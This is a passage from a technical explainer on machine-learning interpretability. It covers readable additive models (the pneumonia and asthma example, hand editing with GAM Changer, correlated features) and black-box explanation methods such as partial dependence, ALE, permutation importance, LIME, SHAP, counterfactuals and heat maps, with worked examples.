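Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide on admissions would have sent asthmatic patients home, depriving them of the care that had kept their death rate low.

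The researchers rejected the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. Nobody had observed the asthma rule in the networks, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature. They worried more about similar patterns they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but only as one negative weight that a person could set to zero or make positive.

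Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with an additive model. The dataset described 14,199 patients by 46 features each, and 10.86 percent of the patients had died. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model consisted of 46 single-feature plots and 10 heat maps, and the plot for asthma again showed a lower risk. The plots for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risks, which the original researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care.

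The plots also revealed oddities in the records. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no patients in that range. The hospital records apparently listed every normal heart rate as zero.

| Model | AUC on the pneumonia test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (an average of many trees) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
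| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 pairs | 0.858 |

The additive model was therefore at least as accurate as the opaque tree models, although all the scores were within 0.02 of each other. The new comparison did not include a neural network. In the 1990s, the networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put them roughly level with the additive model. The much larger gap of 0.86 to 0.77 came from a different dataset.

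### Editing a model by hand

Caruana and colleagues proposed either deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for such edits. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, joins its ends with a straight line or makes it rise steadily. A physician and three researchers used the tool on the pneumonia model. They set the effect of asthma to zero. They also smoothed a sudden jump in risk between the ages of 86 and 87, because it could lead a hospital to underestimate the danger to patients just under 87.

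The curve for age also dropped sharply after 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. The small number of patients that old might explain the drop, or people who live that long might have good genes. The team raised that part of the curve to the level of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 and made two more predictions wrong, lowering accuracy by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

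Accuracy on old cases can't show whether such an edit is right, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, and correcting the asthma term makes the predictions for them worse. The editor has to rely on outside knowledge, and people who lack it, or who have a motive to manipulate the model, can use the same tool. Wang and colleagues therefore made GAM Changer record every edit and let users reverse it, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prevent harmful or malicious changes.

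### Different weights, same predictions

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once from a tax return and once from a bank, and the two columns are identical in all the training data. The three linear models below then fit the data equally well.

| Weight on tax income | Weight on bank income | Output if both incomes are 3 | Output if tax income is 3 and bank income is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
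| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | −3 | 6 | 9 |

Someone reading the first model would conclude that bank income is irrelevant. In the second, it counts as much as tax income, and in the third, it counts against the applicant. The training data give no reason to prefer any of these models over the others. They make different predictions only when a new applicant's two incomes differ.

Features that are merely correlated cause a milder form of the problem. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on features 1, 5 and 6. A model that used features 1, 3 and 6 did almost as well as one that used 1, 5 and 6, with a typical error of 0.539 compared with 0.528, because feature 3 largely determined feature 5. Anyone reading the model with feature 3 would see a curve for that feature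 and no sign of feature 5.

The same thing happens with real data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained additive models on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida. One model showed a strong effect of race and another showed none, although their accuracy was similar. An auditor who read only one of them could conclude that race had a strong effect or that it had none, depending on the model.

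One remedy is sparsity, or using as few features as possible. This rules out the second and third income models, but the choice between (2, 0) and (0, 2) is still arbitrary. The lasso doesn't fully resolve the problem either, because it penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 8 for the third model but 2 for the other two. Penalizing the sum of squares instead gives 4, 2 and 34, which favours (1, 1). That choice is stable, but it keeps both columns.

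Sparsity can also harm small groups. Chang and colleagues compared the standard EBM, which trains on each feature in turn, with a version that always picks the most useful feature next and so relies mostly on a few. On American census data about income, the sparse version's loss was 5 percent higher overall but 19 percent higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 members. On the COMPAS data, race had almost no effect in the sparse version. They warn that in such a model, features correlated with race may carry the effect instead, where a reader is unlikely to notice it.

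Another remedy is to treat correlated features as a group. In all three income models the weights add up to 2, so raising both incomes by one unit raises the output by 2. But this doesn't show which income matters, and the total is of little use for an applicant whose two incomes differ. For additive models, *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes a training penalty on correlation between the curves. Zhang and colleagues tried it on two strongly correlated features. The curves became less correlated but still depended on each other in nonlinear ways, so the separate effect of each feature remained unclear.

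Correlation between features also limits what a manual edit can achieve. The pneumonia model includes wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are common among people with asthma, so setting the asthma term to zero removes only the part of the effect that training assigned to that term. Deleting the asthma column and retraining could be worse, because the other features could absorb more of the effect.

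### Weights and causes

The asthma term correctly described the model's calculation and reflected what had happened to the patients in the data. It was wrong only as a claim about what asthma does to people with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues warn that people are tempted to draw such causal claims from readable models. Adding or removing features and retraining would change many of the curves, even though the disease had not changed.

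Asthma was easy to spot because physicians already knew it is dangerous. The model's age curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86, but nobody has a firm expectation about those. The first might reflect retirement, when many Americans change health insurance, and the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Either jump could also be due to chance or to an unmeasured correlated feature, and the plot looks the same in every case.

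Developers can build some causal knowledge into a model with a monotonic constraint, which forces a curve to only rise or only fall. But this constrains only the direction of an effect. If a developer required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, training would set asthma's effect to zero, because zero is the permitted value closest to the pattern in the data. The model would still lack the true risk to an untreated asthmatic patient, since hardly any went untreated, and withholding care to find out would be unethical.

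A constraint can also remove a pattern that makes sense. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model in which the predicted chance of repayment rose as debt payments went from 0 to 3 percent of income. Five found this plausible, because people with no debts often have little experience with credit. Two of the five flattened the curve anyway. One wanted a steady relationship and expected other features to account for inexperience. The other explained, "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt." That is a reasonable policy for a lender, but the change reflects a judgment about fairness and doesn't correct an error about who repays.

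### How much a person can read

No experiment has established how many rules or plots a person can handle. Caruana and colleagues recommend showing experts every term when a model has fewer than about 100, but this is a judgment from experience. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020), twelve doctors each studied eight plots and judged 83 percent of yes-or-no statements about them correctly, though they disagreed about which plots contradicted medical knowledge and should be removed.

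In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) started with 1,423 features from a hospital in Münster. They capped the model at 80 curves and 20 heat maps so that two senior physicians and the developer could inspect all of it in a reasonable time. The cap shows how much one team was prepared to review, but it is little evidence of how well they would remember earlier curves when they reached later ones.

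Cutting the model from 1,423 curves to 80 did not clearly worsen its predictions. Its AUC rose from 0.652 to 0.681, while a second measure, which gives more weight to the share of flagged patients who return to intensive care, fell from 0.151 to 0.130. Both changes were about as large as the variation between training runs. The same cut may do more harm on other datasets, particularly if many weak features matter together.

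When a whole model is too large to read, people can still read individual predictions, as with the 10,000-leaf tree. Caruana and colleagues trained another additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and listed the six largest contributions for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted probability of 93 percent, and the six terms, all drug doses, suggested aggressive chemotherapy. A physician would find this informative, but more than two thirds of the increase in the patient's score over the baseline came from terms that weren't on the list. The six terms add up to 1.54 on the log-odds scale, and the total increase was about 4.9.

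### Curves that nobody can explain

A plot can show a curve exactly and still leave the reader puzzled. In a childhood sepsis model that Wang and colleagues edited, the predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F, and the physician knew of no reason why 96 should be more dangerous than 95. The twelve doctors in Münster said that complicated shapes, weak effects, outliers and steps of uneven width, among other things, made plots hard to interpret.

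Simpler curves are easier to describe, but they can hide real patterns in the data. Chang and colleagues found that the EBM's jagged curve showed a sharp drop in predicted deaths in intensive care when a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood was exactly 332. Staff often hadn't taken this measurement in healthier patients, and someone preparing the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. A model with smooth curves could not represent the drop, so its curve was distorted between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients in that range.

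In the pneumonia study, medical experts had divided the continuous features into ranges that would be easy to print on a card, with ten ranges for age. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on these ranges instead of the original values, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its advantage over logistic regression.

Heat maps are even harder to combine. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model of bicycle rentals that needed one curve and seven heat maps to show the effect of the hour. The paper's alternative replaces heat maps with separate curves, in this case one for working days, with commuting peaks, and one for days off, with a broad midday rise. The method adds about eight curves to a typical model. It can also create hidden jumps, because moving to a later hour may change which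 temperature curve applies.

### Features that nobody understands

Even a short rule explains little if the reader doesn't understand its terms. "If GTP is high and serum creatinine is low, predict smoker" is as simple as any rule in the loan tree, but most people don't know what either substance is. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a questionnaire to measure this problem. People rate how well they understand each feature on a five-point scale, and the feature's score is the average rating.

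Features with familiar names can still score poorly. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) report a pilot with 54 raters in which the hardest feature in a medical dataset was "hearing (left)", ahead of the names of enzymes. They suspect that people understood the word but not the units. If so, a developer could fix the problem by adding a short note to the label.

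Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test later that year in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They took the eight or nine most informative features in each of two datasets, kept the five that people understood best, and compared models using those five with models using the five most informative. For predicting smoking, age and weight replaced GTP and creatinine. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for smokers and for non-smokers, was 75.5 percent with the understandable features and 75.4 percent with the most informative ones. For predicting which customers would leave a phone company, it was 75.3 percent with the understandable features and 75.4 percent with the most informative ones.

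The models were random forests, which are opaque, and the explanations were sentences listing the features that counted for and against each prediction. Sixty people compared the two versions side by side and preferred the one with understandable features about 65 percent of the time for the phone company and 72 percent for smoking. Another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, and their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. Neither group was tested on their understanding.

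The pilot also tested single decision trees, which people can read directly. Choosing understandable features lowered the trees' balanced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points for the phone company and 0.5 for smoking. Limiting the models to five features may reduce accuracy much more. On smoking, a random forest averaged 83 percent with all 24 medical features, compared with about 75.5 percent for either set of five. For the phone company, the five-feature models did slightly better than a forest with all 19 features, though the five-feature models had been tuned.

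## How input-output methods display a model's behaviour

An examiner using the black-box approach queries a model by submitting an input and recording the output. Most black-box methods therefore work the same way on a scorecard, gradient-boosted trees or a neural network. They differ in which inputs the examiner changes and how the examiner summarizes the outputs. These choices greatly affect the results, and several of the methods below give different answers even for the function f = x₁·x₂.

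### Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. To draw one for income, the examiner follows these steps:

1. Take a set of real cases, such as 1,000 past applicants.
2. Set everyone's income to 20,000, leave their other features alone and query the model for each of them.
3. Average the 1,000 predictions.
4. Repeat with 30,000, 40,000 and so on, and plot the averages against income.

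If x is the chosen value and cᵢ stands for the other features of case i, the height of the curve is

PD(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, cᵢ)

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which has a separate line for each case. Averaging these lines gives the partial dependence curve.

The difference between the individual curves and their average, the partial dependence curve, matters for f = x₁·x₂ when x₂ is +1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half. The individual curves for x₁ slope upwards in the first half and downwards in the second. At x₁ = 3 the outputs are 3 and −3, which average to zero, as they do at every other value of x₁. The partial dependence curve is therefore flat, and someone who saw only this curve would conclude that x₁ has no effect.

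Goldstein and colleagues reproduced this pattern with boosted trees trained on 1,000 artificial cases. They also found a milder version in Boston housing data. The average curve for the age of a neighbourhood's homes was almost flat, but the predicted price rose with age in some neighbourhoods and fell in others. Colouring the lines by number of rooms suggested that age tended to raise the predicted price where homes had more rooms and lower it where they had fewer.

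If all the individual curves are parallel, the feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features. But this also depends on which output the examiner plots. In the loan model, the curves for missed payments are parallel if they show the score z, but not if they show the probability of repayment:

| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original applicant | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
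| An applicant whose other terms add up to 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence combines each value of a feature with every case, including cases where that value is unrealistic. If the loan data included mortgage payments, the curve for income would use the model's prediction for someone who earns 15,000 a year and pays 40,000 towards a mortgage. The training data contain nobody like this, so the model extrapolates.

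*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows how correlated predictors can distort a partial dependence curve. Apley generated 200 cases in which x₁ and x₂ were nearly equal and the outcome was x₁ + x₂², then trained a tree with 100 leaves. Calculating partial dependence at a low value of x₁ meant pairing it with high values of x₂. The tree had no data for those pairs and its predictions for them were much too high, so the curve was also much too high at low values of x₁.

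One could instead average the predictions only for cases whose x₁ is already close to the chosen value. This avoids the empty regions, but cases with a high x₁ also have a high x₂, so the curve for x₁ would include the effect of x₂ as well. Apley's solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), averages differences between predictions:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals with about equal numbers of cases.
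2. For each case in an interval, query the model twice, once with the feature at the lower edge of the interval and once with it at the upper edge. Leave the other features alone and subtract the first output from the second.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, and shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

Before the final shift, the height of the curve at x is

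Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ) ]

where k runs over the intervals up to the one that contains x, zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the edges of interval k, and i runs over its nₖ cases. For a model that has learned x₁ + x₂² exactly, each difference is (zₖ + x₂²) − (zₖ₋₁ + x₂²) = zₖ − zₖ₋₁. The x₂ terms cancel, and the differences add up to the correct straight line. When Apley trained neural networks on 50 new samples of similar data, the ALE curves were close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

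With f = x₁·x₂, the two methods can give different curves even if the model extrapolates perfectly. Suppose x₂ is +1 whenever x₁ is positive and −1 whenever x₁ is negative. The partial dependence curve is still flat, because it averages over both values of x₂ at each x₁. The ALE curve is a V with its lowest point at zero, because it uses only the x₂ that occurs with each x₁. The V matches the predictions for real cases, while the flat line averages over combinations, half of which never occur. Apley discusses a similar example with correlated normal variables and doesn't declare either curve correct. When an interaction is this strong, he advises against interpreting the curve for a single feature on its own.

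ALE also needs fewer queries than partial dependence. It takes two per case however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence takes one per case for every point on the curve. For the 30,162 people in a census dataset that Apley analysed, a partial dependence curve with 50 points would take about 1.5 million queries and an ALE curve about 60,000. Researchers now use ALE routinely. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, presents a rule-based prediction method and uses ALE with 20 intervals to plot how each continuous feature changes a predicted hazard.

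### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. It requires cases with known outcomes, unlike the curves above:

1. Measure the model's error on these cases, which should not be the ones used for training.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each case receives the value of another case at random.
3. Query the model again and measure the new error.
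4. Restore the column and repeat with the next feature.

In *Random Forests*, the statistician Leo Breiman applied this procedure to the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues. The model predicted whether each member was a Republican or a Democrat. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A new forest trained on that vote alone had an error of 4.3 percent, about the same as with all 16 votes.

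Breiman reported the percentage increase in error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the error after shuffling by the error before it. If the error rises from 10 to 20 percent, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the feature. The ratio can be below 1 if, for instance, the model treats a feature as a good sign when it is a bad one, so that shuffling it reduces the error.

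Permutation importance can detect effects that cancel out in a partial dependence curve. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a model predicts their product without error. The partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, but shuffling x₁ gives about half the predictions the wrong sign, so accuracy falls from 100 to about 50 percent. The drop in accuracy doesn't show whether increasing x₁ raises or lowers the prediction. Fisher and colleagues' ratio is undefined here because the original error is zero.

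A high importance score also doesn't mean that a new model would need the feature. In Breiman's diabetes data, variable 2 was by far the most important when measured by shuffling, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error of 29.7 percent. Adding variable 8 lowered the error only to 29.4 percent, because variable 8 contained much of the same information as variable 2. Adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4 percent.

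Shuffling can create the same unrealistic combinations as partial dependence. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes conditional versions, which use only replacement values that are plausible given the case's other features.

### Surrogates

A surrogate is a readable model that imitates an opaque one. The examiner runs the opaque model on many cases, then trains a readable model, such as a short decision tree, to predict its outputs instead of the true outcomes. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of new cases on which the two models agree. People can read the tree using the methods already described, but this explains the surrogate rather than the opaque model itself.

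A larger surrogate tree usually imitates the model better but is harder to read. A four-leaf tree might agree with a loan model on 88 percent of applicants, and a forty-leaf one on 96 percent. In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) let the user choose the trade-off. Their program returns several trees, none of which is beaten by another on both accuracy and readability. It first searches for good candidates within a time limit. It then uses a logic solver to check that no tree with slightly better scores exists, and replaces any candidate that fails the check.

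A surrogate can be trained on recorded outputs, so outsiders can use one even when they can't submit queries. Fisher and colleagues used this approach to study COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They considered every model in a flexible class that predicted the scores about equally well, rather than a single surrogate, and calculated the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex among them. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the surrogates relied on these features as much as COMPAS did, which is hard to verify without access to COMPAS.

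### LIME

A surrogate that has to imitate only the predictions near one case can be much simpler. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which usually fits a short linear model g by minimizing

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a variant of the original case and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the case it keeps. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the variant and the original grows, and σ controls how quickly it shrinks. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for models with more than K terms, which simply means that no explanation may be longer than K. The procedure is:

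1. Divide the case into parts that people can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Create several thousand variants by removing parts at random.
3. Query the model for each variant.
4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original.
5. Select K parts with the lasso and fit their weights by least squares.

If removing a feature means setting it to 0, the calculation for f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1) is short because there are only four variants. Let D² be the number of removed features and σ = 1.

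| Variant | Output of f | Weight | Output of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.14 | −0.53 |

The best fit is g = −0.53 + 0.73·z₁ + 0.73·z₂, so LIME assigns each feature 0.73. If all four variants had equal weight, each feature would get 0.50 and g would predict only 0.75 at the original point. The explanation therefore depends on σ, which the user has to choose.

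Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on test data. The high accuracy had concealed a problem that appeared in the explanation for one post, which gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from email headers that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of these were in the atheism group.

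With 5,000 variants of the input, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining a prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes. The method can't reveal some behaviour, however many variants it uses. For instance, if a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, removing individual patches won't show this, because the tone belongs to the whole image.

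### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when they join each possible group of colleagues. To explain a prediction, the examiner treats the features as employees and the output as profit. For a model with d features, the attribution of feature i is

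φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum includes every set S of features that excludes i. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the others have replacement values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline that supplies the replacement values:

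- v(neither) = f(0, 0) = 0
- v(x₁ only) = f(1, 0) = 0
- v(x₂ only) = f(0, 1) = 0
- v(both) = f(1, 1) = 1

Feature 1 can join either an empty set or one that contains feature 2. Each case has a weight of ½, so φ₁ = ½ · (0 − 0) + ½ · (1 − 0) = 0.5. By symmetry, φ₂ is also 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating such values. They proved that only one way of dividing up a prediction has all of these properties:

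- The attributions and the starting value add up to the prediction.
- Parts that are missing from the case get zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall.

They also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if there is no complexity penalty and the closeness weights are replaced by

π(z′) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, m) · m · (d − m) ]

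where m is the number of features present and C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m features out of d. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are present, so the fit has to match both of those outputs exactly. In the example above, this forces the starting value to be 0 and the two weights to add up to 1. The fit then gives each feature 0.5 instead of 0.73.

Shapley values also give a rule for dividing the loan applicant's probability among the features, which the terms of the logistic regression could not do. Suppose the baseline is someone who earns 40,000, has a debt ratio of 0.3 and has missed no payments. Their probability of repayment is 0.89, compared with the applicant's 0.35. The three features form eight combinations, so eight queries are enough. The missed payments account for 32.7 percentage points of the difference, the debts for 11.4 and the income for 9.5.

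In the original regression table, the same income raised the score by 1.5 because the table compared it with an income of zero. Here it counts against the applicant because the baseline person earns more. Both numbers are correct, but a reader needs to know which baseline each one uses. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with a feature for gender. With a baseline of all zeros, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if they are coded as 1, although both versions of the model make the same predictions.

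### Replacing absent features

Examiners usually average over many replacement values to avoid relying on one baseline. They can draw these values independently of the features that are present, or conditionally on those features so that the replacements fit the rest of the case.

The choice between independent and conditional replacement matters for the lender that recorded every income twice. Suppose its model multiplies the tax-return income by 2 and ignores the bank income. An applicant has 3 in both columns and the average is 2, so the prediction is 6, the average prediction is 4, and the difference of 2 is divided between the two incomes. With independent replacement, tax income gets 2 and bank income gets 0. With conditional replacement, each gets 1, because knowing either income reveals the other and raises the expected prediction from 4 to 6.

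*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between independent and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. Independent replacement shows which columns the model uses, which helps a developer debug it. Conditional replacement shows which information the prediction depends on, and Chen and colleagues suggest it for detecting whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated columns. Conditional replacement can also be confusing. In one model of mortality, it gave high importance to body mass index, which the model didn't use, because the index was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure.

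Independent replacement is easier to calculate, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that it can be applied to an existing model without significant modifications. Conditional replacement requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. The examiner can't just look up similar people, because hardly anyone in the data will share a height of, say, 5.879 feet, let alone several such values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values conditionally but suggested assuming the features are independent to make the calculation practical, so "SHAP value" can refer to either version.

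The number of combinations doubles with each feature and exceeds a billion with thirty features, so general-purpose programs evaluate only a sample of them. One method puts the features in a random order, switches them one at a time from their replacement values to their actual values, records each change in the output and averages the changes over many orders. The estimates vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues compared several sampling methods on XGBoost models. A version of Lundberg and Lee's weighted regression converged fastest with 10 and 79 features, but with 280 features, taking more samples for the features whose contributions varied most worked better.

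### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have offered a loan if they had earned £45,000.

Suppose the lender in the running example approves anyone whose probability of repayment is at least 0.5. With one missed payment instead of two, the applicant's probability would rise from 0.35 to 0.55, and the lender would approve the loan. Either an income slightly over 42,000 or a debt ratio slightly below 0.3 would also be enough.

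Deciding which change is smallest requires a common scale for payments, money and ratios. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people. If this is 1 for missed payments, 10,000 for income and 0.1 for debt ratio, the three changes have sizes of 1, 1.2 and 2, and the missed payment is the smallest. If incomes varied by 15,000, the income change would have a size of only 0.8 and would be the smallest instead. The full search minimizes

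λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x′ is the changed case, y′ is the desired output and d is the total size of the changes. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Wachter and colleagues tested the search on a neural network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. They looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. When they didn't rescale the features, the search proposed earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, which are impossible. When they did, it found that one student would get an average prediction with a test score of 34.0 instead of 39.0. For the Black students, it changed their race to white as well as changing their test scores, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But if the smallest change leaves race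 the same, the prediction may still depend on race.

The smallest change may also be of little use to the applicant, who can't undo a missed payment but may be able to reduce their debts. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend considering several different counterfactuals and which features a person can change.

Despite the paper's title, its search used Adam, a standard algorithm that trains networks by following gradients. People who can only submit queries have to try out changes to the input or estimate the gradients from many outputs, which is easy with three features but slow with hundreds.

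### Heat maps for images

Occlusion is the simplest method for images. The examiner covers one patch with a grey square, records how far the model's score for "cat" falls, and repeats this for every patch. Colouring each patch by the size of the fall produces a heat map. If the score falls from 0.90 to 0.55 when the square covers an ear, but only to 0.89 when it covers the wall, the ear appears bright on the map and the wall appears dark. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16, so the map takes 197 queries, including one for the uncovered image.

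Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time, so its values don't have to add up to the prediction. For f = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature gets 1 and the values add up to 2. If the function returned the larger of the two features, each would get 0, because the other would be enough to keep the output at 1. The same problem could occur with a picture of an animal if either ear is enough for the model to recognise it. When a square is used to cover part of an image, its colour also matters, since a grey square changes almost nothing on a grey elephant.

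A gradient heat map shows how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The program calculates this by working backwards from the output through every layer of the network, using the weights and the intermediate values. One backward pass covers all the pixels. Without access to the weights, an examiner would have to slightly change each of the image's 150,528 colour values separately and query the model each time.

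Like the tree version of Shapley values, gradient methods lie between the two strategies because they require access to the model's internals but show only which inputs matter. The same is true of Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP, which also passes attributions backwards through a network.

A gradient describes a model's behaviour only very close to one input. For f = x₁·x₂, the gradient is 1 for each feature at (1, 1) but 0 for each at (0, 0). Integrated Gradients, one of the methods surveyed in Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), each feature's gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1, so each feature gets 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey argue that all attribution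 methods make assumptions of this kind, and that anyone who publishes a heat map should also report the baseline and the other choices behind it.

### Access and cost

In the table, n is the number of cases, K the number of points on a curve and d the number of features.

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost in model queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence and individual curves | How does the prediction change with one feature, on average and for each case? | Queries and a set of cases | K × n per feature |
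| Accumulated local effects | How does the prediction change with one feature among realistic cases? | Queries and a set of cases | 2n per feature |
| Permutation importance | How much does accuracy depend on a feature? | Queries and cases with known outcomes | n at the start, then n per feature for each shuffle |
| Global surrogate | Which simple rules roughly reproduce the model? | Queries or recorded outputs | One per training case, or none with recorded outputs |
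| LIME | Which parts of this case matter most in a simple local imitation? | Queries | One per variant, often thousands |
| Shapley values | How much did each feature contribute to this prediction? | Queries and a baseline or set of cases | 2ᵈ per baseline if exact, or d + 1 per sampled order and baseline |
| Counterfactual | What small change would flip this decision? | Queries, though gradients speed up the search | One per change tried |
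| Occlusion | Which regions of this image does the output depend on? | Queries | One per patch, plus one |
| Gradient heat map | Which pixels would change the output most if altered slightly? | The network's weights and structure | One forward and one backward pass |

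## What input-output methods reveal and what they miss

Input-output methods let an examiner compare very different models by running the same test on all of them. For example, shuffling the income column shows which of three lenders' models depends most on income, even if the models have nothing in common inside. Comparing their parameters would not show this, because a weight in a logistic regression means something different from a weight in the middle of a neural network.

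Input-output methods have also exposed models that rely on irrelevant cues, such as the email headers in the newsgroup posts. *UNBOX* (2026) presents a way to find such cues in image classifiers from their output probabilities alone. A program repeatedly revises a text description of an image to increase the probability that the classifier assigns to a chosen class. For the class "daisy", the strongest cue was the vegetation in the background rather than the form of the flower.

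Nobody knows in advance which cues an ordinary classifier uses, so such a finding is hard to check. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a test that plants a known cue. The experimenters add a block of solid colour to training images, in a fixed position and with a different colour for each class. They train 11 classifiers, raising the share of images with blocks from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They measure each classifier's reliance on the blocks as its accuracy on clean images minus its accuracy on images with blocks, so scores of 60 percent without blocks and 90 percent with them give a gap of −30 points. They then check whether the attributions for the real content of the images change in step with this gap.

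### What a finite number of queries leaves open

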